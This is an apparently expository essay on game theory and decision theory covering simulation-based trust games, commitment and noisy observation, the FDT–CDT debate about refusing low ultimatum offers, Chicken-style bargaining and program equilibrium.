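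If Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI, there is an equilibrium in which the company defects 7% of the time and Alice simulates five times out of six, otherwise trusting the AI without checking. Neither side can gain by changing its strategy. Cooperating earns the company $25,000. Defecting earns it $150,000 the one time in six that Alice doesn't simulate, which also averages $25,000. Simulating costs Alice $7,000 and removes a 7% chance of losing $100,000, an expected loss of $7,000.

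Alice would simulate just as often if it cost less. Simulating five times out of six keeps the company indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and the company's payoffs do not depend on what Alice pays. If simulating cost $1,000, the company would defect only 1% of the time.

Both players gain in the trust game because simulation lets the company make a believable promise. A responder's commitment to refuse is a threat, and if it works, it only moves money from the proposer to the responder. Kovařík and colleagues also construct a game in which the players can profit only if simulation is neither free nor too expensive. That game would be unfair to the player who can simulate if she never did so, and unfair to the other player if she always did.

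All these results assume that a simulator makes the best reply to whatever it learns. Kovařík and colleagues make this assumption to simplify the analysis, and they acknowledge that it limits how widely the results apply. The assumption excludes threats that the simulator would not want to carry out.

The responder's advantage in the ultimatum game depends on the model's assumption that the responder can commit in advance and the proposer can't. The responder gets $9 only because the proposer, having seen its policy, prefers $1 to nothing. If the proposer never offered more than $5, whatever the simulation showed, a responder that refused everything below $9 would earn nothing and would do better to accept $5. The model's result is therefore not evidence that responders have an advantage when both players can commit.

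### Unpredictable randomisation

The 2023 paper also assumes that simulation reveals how any randomisation will turn out. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) ask what changes if simulation reveals only the probabilities. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who can foresee the opponent's exact move wins every time, but knowing only that the opponent picks each move a third of the time gives no advantage.

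The difference matters to a responder that refuses low offers only some of the time. Suppose the responder always accepts $5 and tosses a coin to decide whether it would accept $1. A proposer that knows only the probabilities expects $4.50 from offering $1 and $5 from offering $5, so it offers $5. A proposer that can foresee the coin toss offers $1 when the responder would accept it and $5 otherwise, so the responder gets $3 on average.

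Unpredictable randomisation can also destroy the benefits of simulation. In the 2024 paper's version of the trust game, Bob's robot asks Alice for a loan of $100,000. Each side gains $20,000 if the robot cooperates, but it can steal the loan instead. Alice can pay $2,000 to analyse the robot. If the analysis reveals the robot's exact move, there is again an equilibrium in which both gain.

If the analysis reveals only probabilities, Bob is tempted to replace a robot that always cooperates with one that cooperates 83.5% of the time. Trusting this robot is still worth about $200 to Alice on average, so she will go ahead if she has already paid for the analysis. But the analysis costs $2,000, so she won't buy it. Without it, she walks out rather than trust the robot blindly.

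Kovařík and colleagues generalise this to games in which the simulated player sees the other's move before acting. In such games, simulation that reveals only probabilities creates no equilibrium that is better for both players. The responder in the ultimatum game sees the offer before acting, but the theorem doesn't strictly apply. It assumes that the simulated player never makes a reply that is worse for both, and refusing $1 is such a reply. The conclusion still holds, because every division of the $10 is already an equilibrium outcome, so no new equilibrium could be better for both.

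Learning only the probabilities can still help both players when the simulator has a good alternative. Suppose Alice could also lend on safer terms, which halve the profits and limit a theft to $25,000. If Bob let the robot's rate of cooperation fall below about 88%, Alice would switch to the safer terms and he would earn less. Both players gain if the analysis is cheap enough. This weaker kind of simulation also removes the danger in the game with the joint account, since a partner who learns only that the password is random cannot guess it.

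### What a commitment needs

A commitment to refuse helps the responder only if it changes the proposer's prediction. If the responder binds itself after the proposer makes the prediction, the offer is still $1, and the responder has to turn it down. The same happens if the responder binds itself in time but the proposer doesn't find out. Schelling describes a commitment that the other side cannot see as a needless surrender of flexibility.

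Bargainers therefore sometimes fight over whether their talks should be public. A union that negotiates with many employers can stake its reputation on not backing down, but only if the other employers will learn both what it demanded and what it settled for. An employer with no other negotiations has no such reputation to stake, and may try to keep the talks secret.

A commitment also has to be hard to fake. Every responder would like the proposer to believe that it refuses low offers, even if it would accept them, so an announcement proves little. Schelling points out that it is easier to prove something true than something false, so the house buyer who wants the seller to believe that he won't pay more than $16,000 does best to make it true. Programs can try to prove their commitments by sharing source code, but Kovařík and colleagues note that this may conflict with protecting privacy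 or trade secrets.

Finally, the commitment must be hard to undo, and the house buyer's bet was too easy to undo. A program that could rewrite itself after receiving the offer would have the same weakness. People often rely on reputation to make a commitment hold. Schelling observes that an insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a private citizen, because backing down would hurt it in later cases. Reputation doesn't help in an ultimatum game that two strangers play once, so the responder there needs a commitment that holds even if nobody will ever deal with it again.

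### When the proposer's view is noisy

No real proposer sees the responder's policy perfectly. Bagwell (1995) argued in *Commitment and observability in games* that even slight noise in what the follower observes eliminates the leader's advantage.

*Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) tested this with a game in which the leader and the follower each choose S or C. The follower does best to match the leader. The leader gets 4.80 if both choose S and 3.20 if both choose C. When the follower sees the leader's choice perfectly, the leader chooses S and the follower matches it.

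Now suppose the follower receives a signal of the leader's choice that is wrong 1% of the time. If the follower is certain that the leader chooses C, it will treat any signal of S as an error and play C regardless. The leader then gets 3.20 from C and only 1.60 from S, so it chooses C, and this is an equilibrium. If the follower is instead certain that the leader chooses S, it will always play S, but this is not an equilibrium because the leader could get 6.40 by switching to C. The only pure equilibrium therefore gives the leader 3.20, the same as if the follower received no signal.

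van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this holds only if the players never randomise. They showed that Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the outcome with perfect observation, provided the noise is small. In Huck and Müller's game with 1% noise, the leader chooses S 99% of the time in this equilibrium. The follower plays S after a signal of S, and also about 49% of the time after a signal of C. The leader's average payoff is about 4.78. Because the leader does occasionally choose C, the follower can't dismiss that signal as a mistake.

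*Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) reports a similar result with more players. For almost all payoffs, at least one subgame perfect outcome of the noiseless game remains approximately an equilibrium outcome when the noise is small.

Huck and Müller's experiment supported the reply to Bagwell. In each version of the game, 20 leaders played five rounds against changing partners. With 1% noise, the number choosing S rose from 13 in the first round to 19 in the last. With 10% noise, it rose from 7 to 14. With no noise, it fell from 15 to 14, which Huck and Müller put down partly to boredom. The sample is small, but leaders in the noisy games moved towards S, while Bagwell's result implies that they should have moved towards C.

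A small cost of observing the leader's action can undermine commitment as much as noise does. Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, showed that in many standard games, payoffs are the same whether the follower must pay a little to see the leader's action or cannot see it at all. Intuitively, a follower who is already sure of the leader's choice won't pay to check it. But this result also depends on the setting. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, finds a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment in a contest where the second mover can choose how precise a signal to buy.

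Noise does less harm to a responder in the two-offer ultimatum game than to the leader in Huck and Müller's game. Bagwell's theorem is that the pure equilibria with noisy observation are the same as those with no observation. In the two-offer game, one of these equilibria has the responder accepting only $5 and the proposer offering $5, so noise doesn't remove it. But noise also restores the equilibrium with the low offer, which perfect observation rules out. If the proposer is certain that the responder accepts anything, it will dismiss evidence of a commitment as an error and offer $1, which a responder that really has committed will reject, leaving it with nothing.

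### How accurate the prediction has to be

Suppose the proposer offers $1 to responders it predicts will accept $1, and $5 to those it predicts will refuse $1. Its prediction is right with probability r for both kinds of responder.

A responder that refuses $1 gets $5 when the prediction is right and nothing when it is wrong, so its expected payoff is r·5. A responder that accepts gets $1 when the prediction is right and $5 when the proposer mistakes it for a refuser, an average of r·1 + (1 − r)·5. Refusing is better when

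5r > r + 5(1 − r),

which simplifies to r > 5/9, or about 56%. With 99% accuracy, the refuser expects $4.95 and the accepter $1.04. With a prediction no better than a coin toss, the refuser expects $2.50 and the accepter $3.

A policy of refusing can therefore earn the responder more than a policy of accepting, even when the proposer's prediction is only slightly better than chance. That advantage is calculated before the proposer makes its prediction, and philosophers disagree about whether it still gives the responder a reason to refuse once the proposer has offered $1.

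The calculation also assumes that the proposer trusts its prediction, but whether it should depends on how common refusers are. Suppose the prediction is 90% accurate and only 5% of responders refuse $1. Out of 1,000 responders, the proposer identifies 45 of the 50 refusers, but it also mistakes 95 of the 950 accepters for refusers. About two thirds of the responders it expects to refuse would therefore accept. Offering them $1 earns it about $6.11 on average, compared with $5 from offering $5, so it ignores the prediction and offers everyone $1.

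A proposer who predicts with 90% accuracy offers $5 to predicted refusers only when more than about 8% of responders refuse. With 99% accuracy, the threshold falls to about 0.8%. Even a very accurate proposer will therefore ignore signs of commitment if they think commitment is rare enough, much as Bagwell's follower ignores signs of the leader's choice when already certain of it.

A proposer needs stronger evidence that a responder will refuse before it meets a larger demand. Suppose proposers can make any whole-dollar offer, and refusers turn down everything below $9 while everyone else accepts anything. Offering $9 leaves the proposer $1, while offering $1 leaves it $9 if the responder accepts, so it will offer $9 only if it thinks the chance that $1 will be accepted is below one in nine. With 90% accurate predictions, this requires more than about 47% of responders to be refusers. A responder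 facing an imperfect predictor may therefore earn more by committing to refuse anything below $5 than by holding out for $9.

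## Whether it is rational to carry out the refusal

Suppose a responder's policy is to refuse anything below $5, and the proposer offers it $1 anyway. Refusing would cost the responder a dollar and gain it nothing, because the players will never meet again. CDT recommends accepting. Defenders of logical decision theory think the responder should refuse, for roughly the following reasons:

1. The offer depended on a prediction of the responder's policy.
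2. Responders whose policy is to refuse low offers receive better offers than responders that accept anything.
3. A rational agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it saw the offer.
4. Therefore, a rational responder refuses the $1.

One premise of the argument is that the responder would have chosen whichever policy brings better offers. Critics have attacked every premise, but most of the disagreement is about whether a rational agent must follow the policy it would have chosen.

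### Premise 1: the offer depended on a prediction

Defenders of refusing make a claim about what the responder should imagine when it compares its options. The responder can't change an offer already made, and they don't claim that it can. Under functional decision theory (FDT), the responder should imagine its decision procedure giving a different answer everywhere, including in the proposer's prediction. Arbital argues that this involves no false belief about physics, because the worlds in which the agent chooses differently don't exist. On this argument, no fact settles how the agent must picture those worlds, so it can picture them in whatever way makes it richest.

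However, FDT only takes account of predictions that depend on the agent's decision procedure, and many don't. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) gives an example in which Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English tend to take both, so the predictor only needs to know where the agent comes from. Similarly, a proposer could offer $1 to everyone from a town where people usually accept low offers, including someone who always refuses them. MacAskill thinks that FDT, on its most natural reading, gives the same advice as CDT in such cases.

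He counts this against FDT, because the usual argument for taking one box never depended on how the predictor works. Abram Demski, who defends updateless choice, suggested to him that supporters of FDT could accept the result. They would give up little by accepting it in the ultimatum game, because a proposer that looks only at the responder's home town doesn't make better offers to refusers, so an individual responder gains nothing by being one.

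MacAskill also doubts that there is any fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that displays a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one does not. The two calculators run the same algorithm if the sign means "positive" in that country, but different algorithms if it means "negative". Whether a proposer is running the responder's algorithm may likewise depend on how one interprets the proposer's symbols.

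Schwarz objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that imagining a decision procedure giving a different output means supposing something logically impossible, and in ordinary proofs anything follows from a falsehood. If FDT recommends taking one box, then one could prove that if it recommended two, the second box would be empty, or contain a million, or contain a round square. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures, some of which must be contradictory, and that people often think sensibly about how others will predict them. Their reply suggests that a workable method exists but doesn't supply one.

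The simplest version of the ultimatum game avoids the problem. If the proposer looks up the responder's acceptance policy and makes the best reply to it, anyone can calculate the offer each policy would receive without supposing anything impossible.

### Premise 2: refusers receive better offers

When the only offers are $5 and $1 and the proposer predicts with 99% accuracy, refusers average $4.95 and accepters $1.04, as calculated earlier. Defenders of refusing ask CDT responders, "If you're so rational, why aren't you rich?" People who take one box in Newcomb's problem ask people who take two the same question.

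James Joyce gave a well-known reply in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999). Irv, who got the million, asks Rachel, who took the $1,000, why she isn't rich. Rachel answers that she isn't the kind of person for whom the predictor provides a million. The $1,000 was the most she could get, so she took it. She may wish she had been more like Irv, but she made no mistake. A responder that accepts $1 can say the same, since nobody offered it $5. On this view, a responder benefits from being disposed to refuse but gains nothing by actually refusing.

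Schwarz argues that the comparison depends on how one measures success. If 1,000 refusers and 1,000 accepters face the 99% accurate proposer, 990 of the refusers receive $5 and ten turn down $1, while 990 of the accepters receive $1 and ten receive $5. The refusers earn far more as a group. But among responders offered $1, every accepter ends up a dollar ahead of every refuser, and among those offered $5 they do equally well. Schwarz thinks the better test of a decision theory is how it does across a wide range of situations, however the agent got into them. He admits he can't prove this.

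Yudkowsky and Soares agree that doing well in a rigged problem proves little, as when a predictor pays only agents who always choose the alphabetically first option. But that predictor rewards agents for how they decide, while the one in Newcomb's problem rewards them only for what they do. Any agent that predictably takes one box gets the million. Likewise, any responder in the ultimatum game can get $5 by predictably refusing $1.

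They add a case in which the predictor's behaviour is less contrived, based on an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and offers a ride to the city if the agent will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the payment, but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. CDT and EDT agents know that once they are safe they will see no reason to pay, so they can't honestly promise to, and the driver leaves them behind. The driver just wants to avoid making the trip for nothing, not to punish rational agents, and the proposer in the ultimatum game similarly just wants money.

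Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim that FDT agents do best to "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the problem at hand. They concede that fairness is hard to define precisely. For example, someone might punish any agent that acts as a particular FDT agent would. The punishment depends only on behaviour, yet that FDT agent always loses. Schwarz adds that a CDT supporter could call Newcomb's problem unfair by the same definition, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box.

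He also points out that an agent doesn't need FDT to benefit from refusing. A CDT agent with enough pride would rather suffer than give in to blackmail, and people who know this will leave it alone. In the ultimatum game, such an agent would turn down $1 because it valued its pride more than the dollar. The premise about better offers would still be true, but it would no longer be an argument for a new decision theory. (The responder in the standard game cares only about money, so this solution isn't open to it.)

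### Gauthier, Parfit and Kavka on following a policy

The debate about whether a rational agent should act on a policy that no longer benefits it is older than FDT. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever has the best expected result. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people it expects to cooperate in return, even when cheating them would benefit it more. Gauthier assumed that people are "translucent", meaning that others can guess their disposition better than chance.

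In one of his examples, two people get 2/3 each if both cooperate and 1/3 each if neither does. If one cheats the other, the cheat gets 1 and the victim gets 0. Let p be the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate when they meet, and q the chance that a constrained maximiser is cheated when it meets a straightforward maximiser. If each disposition makes up half the population, constrained maximisers average 1/3 + p/6 − q/6 and straightforward maximisers average 1/3 + q/3. Constrained maximisers therefore do better when p is more than three times q.

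Gauthier concluded that it can be rational to become a constrained maximiser, and that acts that express a rational disposition are rational even when they leave the agent worse off. He also thought that a constrained maximiser should cooperate only on roughly fair terms, because someone known to accept any gain at all invites others to offer very little.

Parfit had already rejected the inference that if it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is rational to act on it. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he uses an example from Schelling in which a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that briefly makes him so irrational that threats don't influence him, which leaves the robber nothing to gain by making them. Taking the drug is rational, but what the man does under its influence is still irrational. By the same reasoning, a responder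 could be rational to take a pill that made it refuse $1 and still be irrational when it refused.

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, published in 1983, shows why the pill matters. A billionaire offers an agent $1,000,000 if, at midnight, the agent intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make the agent ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks the intention, the money arrives in the morning, and the agent may then decide not to drink. The agent may not use side bets or hypnosis to bind itself. Kavka argued that the money is hard to get because the agent can't simply decide to intend to drink when it knows that, by the afternoon, it will have no reason to do so.

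A responder that agrees with Parfit is in the same position. It wants to intend to refuse $1, but it believes that refusing would be irrational when the time came. Without a pill or some other binding device, it can't form the intention, so a proposer that can read its mind offers $1.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) is more optimistic. It accepts, for the sake of argument, that acts such as refusing blackmail are irrational, but recommends a single "great commitment" to do whatever it would have been good to commit to in advance. It argues that people can already influence their later selves, as when someone decides to get up early and then does so despite not wanting to. It leaves open, as an empirical question, whether anyone could keep such a commitment when their life was at stake.

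Other philosophers think no such self-manipulation is needed. In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, Andreou surveys arguments that a rational agent can stick to a plan against its present preferences. According to some, it can be rational not to reconsider the plan. According to others, it is rational to act on the results of whichever way of deliberating is most beneficial.

Gauthier later changed his mind about some of these cases. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he argued that carrying out a plan is rational only if the agent ends up better off than if it had never adopted the plan. Drinking the toxin passes this test, since a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither, and so does paying the driver. Carrying out a failed threat does not pass, because the agent would have been better off never making the threat.

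In the ultimatum game, the responder has to carry out its refusal only when the policy has failed to bring a better offer. If it refuses, it gets nothing, whereas it would have had $1 without the policy. It should therefore accept under Gauthier's later test. One can agree with Yudkowsky and Soares that a rational hitchhiker pays the driver and still think that a rational responder takes the dollar.

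### Yudkowsky and Soares's case for refusing

FDT makes no such distinction. Yudkowsky and Soares give three arguments for acting on the best policy even after seeing that it no longer benefits the agent, and all three apply to the responder.

CDT and EDT agents would bind themselves in advance to refuse $1 if they could. Some argue that if this is rational, it should also be rational to behave predictably as if one were bound, which saves the cost of the binding. Arbital adds that CDT agents waste money. Before the predictor in Newcomb's problem arrived, such an agent would pay $10 for a gunman to threaten to shoot it if it took both boxes. Once the predictor had left, it would pay another $10 to make the gunman go away.

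Another argument is that an EDT responder would pay up to $8 to avoid seeing the offer before it answers. With an accurate predictor, it gets $9 if it answers without seeing the offer and only $1 if it sees the offer first. This conflicts with economists' usual assumption that a rational agent never expects to be worse off for learning something.

Yudkowsky and Soares think both points matter only because of the third, that FDT agents get more of what they want. They say that supporters of every theory would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, and that it would be strange if parents had to hide the correct theory of rationality from their children.

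Some causal decision theorists accept that an agent can rationally want to bind itself and later want to be free. On their view, the agent with the gunman isn't confused, because the first payment causes the predictor to fill the box, and after the predictor has left, the gunman only stops the agent from taking another $1,000.

MacAskill replies that the daughter example bears on a different question. CDT and EDT are theories of which acts are right, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares usually seem to be asking which decision procedure would serve an agent best over its lifetime. The best procedure depends on what the world is like, and for real people it will mostly consist of rough rules of thumb. MacAskill would use CDT to assess both acts and dispositions. It might then be right to be the kind of agent that resists blackmail, even though giving in is the right act.

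### Acting against one's interest in a situation already reached

Schwarz finds FDT's advice about blackmail "insane". Suppose an agent can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once, and is certain that it will never be in a similar situation again. According to FDT, it should not pay, because agents who don't pay rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz replies that this agent is already being blackmailed and can no longer choose to avoid that. He concedes that his opponents find paying equally irrational, and that neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

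MacAskill tries to supply such a premise with Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle that an agent who is certain what each option will bring should choose the one that brings the most. A responder facing a $1 offer has that certainty, so by this principle it should accept.

In his main example, an agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if it takes that box, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who made only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions, put the bomb in Left because she predicted that the agent would take Right. If she had predicted Left, she would have put no bomb there. The agent is the last person in the universe, and nobody will predict its actions again.

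According to MacAskill, FDT recommends taking the Left box and burning to death. But an agent whose policy is to take Left will almost certainly find the box empty and save $100. Before the prediction, the policy is worth the risk unless the agent would pay more than $100 trillion trillion to avoid that death.

Demski accepts this recommendation and rejects Guaranteed Payoffs. He argues that the problem describes a range of possible outcomes because it mentions a failure rate, and that one should judge a policy by how well it does across all of them. A commenter on MacAskill's post adds that the answer depends on what the predictor's simulation saw. If the simulated agent saw no bomb, the real agent can follow the policy "take Left if it is empty and Right if it holds a bomb", and an updateless agent would do so. Similarly, the responder's policy of refusing $1 can influence the offer only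 if the proposer predicts how the responder would react to $1. If the proposer tests only the reaction to $5, the policy achieves nothing.

Refusal looks much worse in the bomb case than in the ultimatum game, where the responder gives up only a dollar. But a principle for choices under certainty should hold whatever the stakes, so anyone who refuses the dollar on FDT's grounds must also reject Guaranteed Payoffs.

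### Three hard cases

The first premise is false if the proposer didn't make a prediction. If the responder knows this, it should accept under both FDT and CDT, as it should with the "5%-Bot" that makes everyone the same offer.

The responder's choice is harder when it can't tell which proposers predict. Suppose a fraction h of proposers predict perfectly, offering $5 to refusers and $1 to accepters, and the rest always offer $1. Refusing $1 offers earns an average of 5h dollars and accepting them earns $1, so refusing is the better policy if more than one proposer in five predicts. Yet a refuser that receives $1 can infer that this proposer didn't predict, because one that did would have offered $5. An updateless responder still refuses, since it chose one answer to all $1 offers before it knew which kind of proposer it would meet.

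The proposer may also have predicted wrongly. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a blackmailer whose computer program will publish a secret, costing the victim $1,000,000, unless the victim pays $1,000. She runs the program only if she predicts payment. Suppose she wrongly predicts payment 0.09% of the time. A policy of refusing then costs $900 on average, while paying costs $1,000, so an FDT agent refuses even when it has received the blackmail letter and knows that she made a mistake. If her error rate were above 0.1%, it would pay. Similarly, in the two-offer ultimatum game, an FDT responder turns down a mistaken $1 offer if the proposer's accuracy is above the 5/9 threshold calculated earlier.

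Some defenders of FDT say that an agent in this position might be only a hypothetical version of itself in the predictor's mind. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real. A responder that knows the proposer has already made its prediction and got it wrong can be equally sure that it is real, so in this case refusing can be defended only by the value of the policy.

Finally, the responder may learn that nobody will ever predict it again. If it learns this before the proposer makes an offer, and the proposer doesn't predict it either, it should accept $1 under every theory. If the offer already reflects a prediction, it should still refuse under FDT. Refusing can no longer protect a reputation or influence future offers, so a CDT agent no longer has any practical reason to refuse.

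Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, gives a more extreme case. A predictor puts everyone to sleep and wakes only those who, it predicts, will cut off one of their own legs thirty years later. Under FDT, a person who woke up should go through with it, even though keeping the leg would have no bad consequences by then. Gauthier's later test also supports cutting off the leg, provided that being awake is worth more than a leg, because without the plan the person would still be asleep. Unlike FDT, it does not support refusing the $1 offer, because the responder has received nothing in return for its policy of refusing.

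## When both sides can commit

A responder committed to refusing everything below $9 succeeds only against a proposer that adapts. But a proposer can also commit, by offering $1 no matter what it learns about the responder. If both commit, both get nothing, so demanding $9 is not a general solution to low offers.

### The demand-or-yield game

The standoff is easiest to analyse in a symmetric game, where it no longer matters who makes the offer. Each player either demands $9 or yields, with the following payoffs (row player's first).

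| | Demand | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | 0, 0 | 9, 1 |
| Yield | 1, 9 | 5, 5 |

This is a version of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. In each of its two pure equilibria, one player demands and the other yields. Each player prefers the equilibrium in which it makes the demand, and the payoffs give no reason to expect one equilibrium rather than the other.

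There is also an equilibrium in which both players randomise. Suppose the opponent demands with probability d. Demanding then earns 9(1 − d) on average, because it pays only when the opponent yields. Yielding earns d + 5(1 − d), or 5 − 4d. A player is willing to randomise only if these are equal:

9 − 9d = 5 − 4d,

which gives d = 0.8. Each player demands 80% of the time and expects $1.80. They both demand 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of the time, and then lose the whole $10.

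Each player would get $5 if both always yielded, but a player that expects the other to yield does better by demanding. Demanding is better whenever the chance of meeting another demand is below 80%, so it can be better even for a player that expects most opponents to demand.

The players lose less when the possible demand is smaller. If the only possible demand is D dollars, with D between 5 and 10, the same calculation shows that each player demands with probability d = (D − 5)/5. When D is $6, each player demands a fifth of the time, they lose the money 4% of the time, and each expects $4.80. When D is $8, they lose it 36% of the time and each expects $3.20. As D approaches $10, both players demand almost every time and expect almost nothing.

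Some players could avoid the waste. If both can see the same coin toss, they might agree that one demands on heads and the other on tails. Each then averages $5, and neither gains by breaking the agreement once the coin has landed. Two copies of the same LDT agent would both yield, because each treats its own choice as determining the other's and so expects $5 if it yields and nothing if it demands. Neither arrangement works against a stranger that runs a different algorithm and has committed to ignoring coins.

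### Why negotiations fail

Economists have used similar models to explain why two sides sometimes fail to make a deal that would benefit both. In 1982 Vincent Crawford built one from Schelling's idea that bargaining is a struggle to commit. Two bargainers each demand a share of the surplus. If their demands are incompatible, each decides whether to stick to its demand or accept the other's offer, without knowing the other's decision. A bargainer that backs down suffers a loss. After making its demand, each bargainer learns how large its own loss would be, but not the other's.

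Dutta (2011) reports in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* that Crawford showed that such bargainers can fail to agree, and that every equilibrium involves some risk of failure if a high cost of backing down is unlikely. The second result may seem backwards, since bargainers who can usually back down at little cost ought to be the least likely to fail.

A variant of the demand-or-yield game suggests why it happens. Suppose a player can only attempt to commit to $9. The attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of what happens to the other player, and a player whose attempt fails yields. Trying makes a difference only when it succeeds. If the other player has also committed, success costs $1, because the player gets nothing instead of $1. Otherwise success gains $4, because the player gets $9 instead of $5. Against an opponent that also tries, an attempt is worthwhile if

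4(1 − q) > q,

which means q < 0.8. Against an opponent that doesn't try, it is always worthwhile. So if attempts succeed less than 80% of the time, both players try. When q is 0.5, they lose the money a quarter of the time and average $3.75 each. An unreliable commitment is tempting because the other player's attempt may well fail.

In *Disagreement and Authority*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007) ask whether negotiators can fail to agree even when each knows the size of the surplus and knows that the other is rational. Their negotiators can make irrevocable commitments at a small cost. In the pure equilibria, one negotiator gets the whole surplus. In the only symmetric equilibrium, the two very probably fail to agree. This fits the formula for d above, in which disagreement becomes almost certain as the demand approaches the whole $10. Side payments don't help, and Ellingsen and Miettinen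 conclude that the only workable alternative to conflict is for one party to have much more authority than the other.

A 2008 model allowed commitments to fail. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* summarizes the result: aggressive and incompatible attempts to commit may be unavoidable if negotiators can make them only before the talks begin. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the negotiators end up in conflict with probability q². Such attempts may be unavoidable for any q below 1 in this model, whereas players in the demand-or-yield game may stop trying to commit once q exceeds 0.8. The results differ because a committed player in the demand-or-yield game leaves the other $1. If the committed player took everything, the other would have nothing to lose by trying to commit as well.

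In *Tough negotiations* (2014), Ellingsen and Miettinen study commitments that wear off at random times, after which a negotiator can make a new one. The negotiators begin with incompatible demands and wait until one side's commitment wears off, which allows a deal. The faster commitments wear off, the more equal the terms of the deal.

### Program equilibrium

The bargainers in these models commit without seeing each other's commitments. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) shows that fully transparent agents can do better, but its proof also shows that almost any other outcome is possible.

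In his setting, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing an action. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs in which neither player could do better by submitting a different one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two copies of a program like CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself, form such an equilibrium.

Tennenholtz extends this to other games by replacing "cooperate" with the player's part in some plan and "defect" with whatever holds the other player to its guaranteed minimum. The players still submit identical texts, but each program checks which player it is acting for. It then carries out that player's part of the plan if the texts match and holds the other player to its minimum if they differ. As long as the plan gives both players at least their guaranteed minimum, neither gains by submitting something else.

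In the demand-or-yield game, a player can always get at least $1 by yielding, and an opponent can limit that player to $1 by demanding. Players can therefore punish each other by demanding, and any plan that gives each player an average of at least $1 can be an equilibrium.

These plans include every division of the $10 that leaves each player at least $1. For an even split, both programs yield. For a split of $7 and $3, the first program demands half the time and the second always yields. The first player then gets $9 or $5, averaging $7, and the second gets $1 or $5, averaging $3. If the first program instead demands with probability p, the players average 5 + 4p and 5 − 4p dollars. Varying p from 0 to 1 gives every division from 5–5 to 9–1, and swapping the players gives the rest. In the ultimatum game the guaranteed minimum is zero, so the $1 limit does not apply.

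Wasteful plans can be equilibria too. Suppose the plan is for each program to demand about 89% of the time. The players lose the money 80% of the time and average $1 each. Neither can do better by submitting a different program, because the other's program would respond by demanding.

Mutual transparency therefore doesn't guarantee a fair division. A player that wants $5 but faces a program built for the 9–1 split can do no better than submit the matching program and take $1. If one player submits a program for an even split and the other submits one for 7–3, the texts don't match, so both programs demand and the players get nothing.

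As with CliqueBots, a single extra space in one text has the same effect. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's equilibria very brittle for this kind of reason. They study programs that run the opponent's program instead of comparing texts, and so treat opponents that behave alike the same way.

For example, a program could yield outright 1% of the time and otherwise simulate the opponent's program playing against it, then copy the result. Two such programs don't simulate each other forever, because one of the simulated programs eventually yields outright. The programs further up the chain copy this, so both players get $5. A program that always demands would average about nine cents against this one. But this doesn't force an opponent to be fair, because a player who knows the other's program will always demand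 still does best by submitting one that always yields.

### Commitments that depend on other commitments

People also use contracts, lawyers or advertisements to make commitments that depend on what others commit to. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2007) develops a general model of such commitments, but first has to address the problem that they can be circular. Suppose two shops each advertise a television for $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both promises, because each price would have to be $50 below the other.

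Their solution lets a commitment depend on the other player's commitment, but not on the action that results. The shops could promise to undercut the competitor's *advertised* price, in which case both would sell at $450. Commitments are also voluntary. A player can choose an action instead, and the other player's commitment can't depend on which one.

In one of their examples, a divorcing couple face a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each can hire a tough or a flexible lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible ones cooperate with each other and are aggressive towards everyone else. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, the lawyers cooperate, and neither spouse can gain by switching to a tough lawyer or handling the case alone.

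Cooperation is harder to arrange when the players need to take different actions. Kalai and colleagues give the example of two firms deciding whether to enter a market. A firm that enters alone earns 10, and if both enter, each earns 1. A firm that stays out earns nothing. The firms can share the market equally by choosing one at random to enter alone. Tennenholtz's programs randomise independently, so they sometimes both enter or both stay out. If each firm enters with the same probability, they average at most about 2.8 each, compared with 5 from a fair draw.

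In the model of Kalai and colleagues, the firms can hold that draw themselves. Each firm names a lottery over outcomes, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the lotteries match, the two numbers are combined to determine the result, for example by adding them and dropping any whole part. If one firm picks its number at random, the result is random whatever number the other picks, so neither can rig the draw. If the lotteries don't match, both firms use their fallback actions.

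With such devices, the players can reach any average payoffs that a lottery over the game's outcomes could produce, as long as each player gets at least its guaranteed minimum. Kalai and colleagues show that conditional commitments make efficient outcomes possible, but not that players will choose fair or efficient ones. A draw that favours the same firm nine times in ten is also an equilibrium, and so is one where both firms always enter and earn 1 each.

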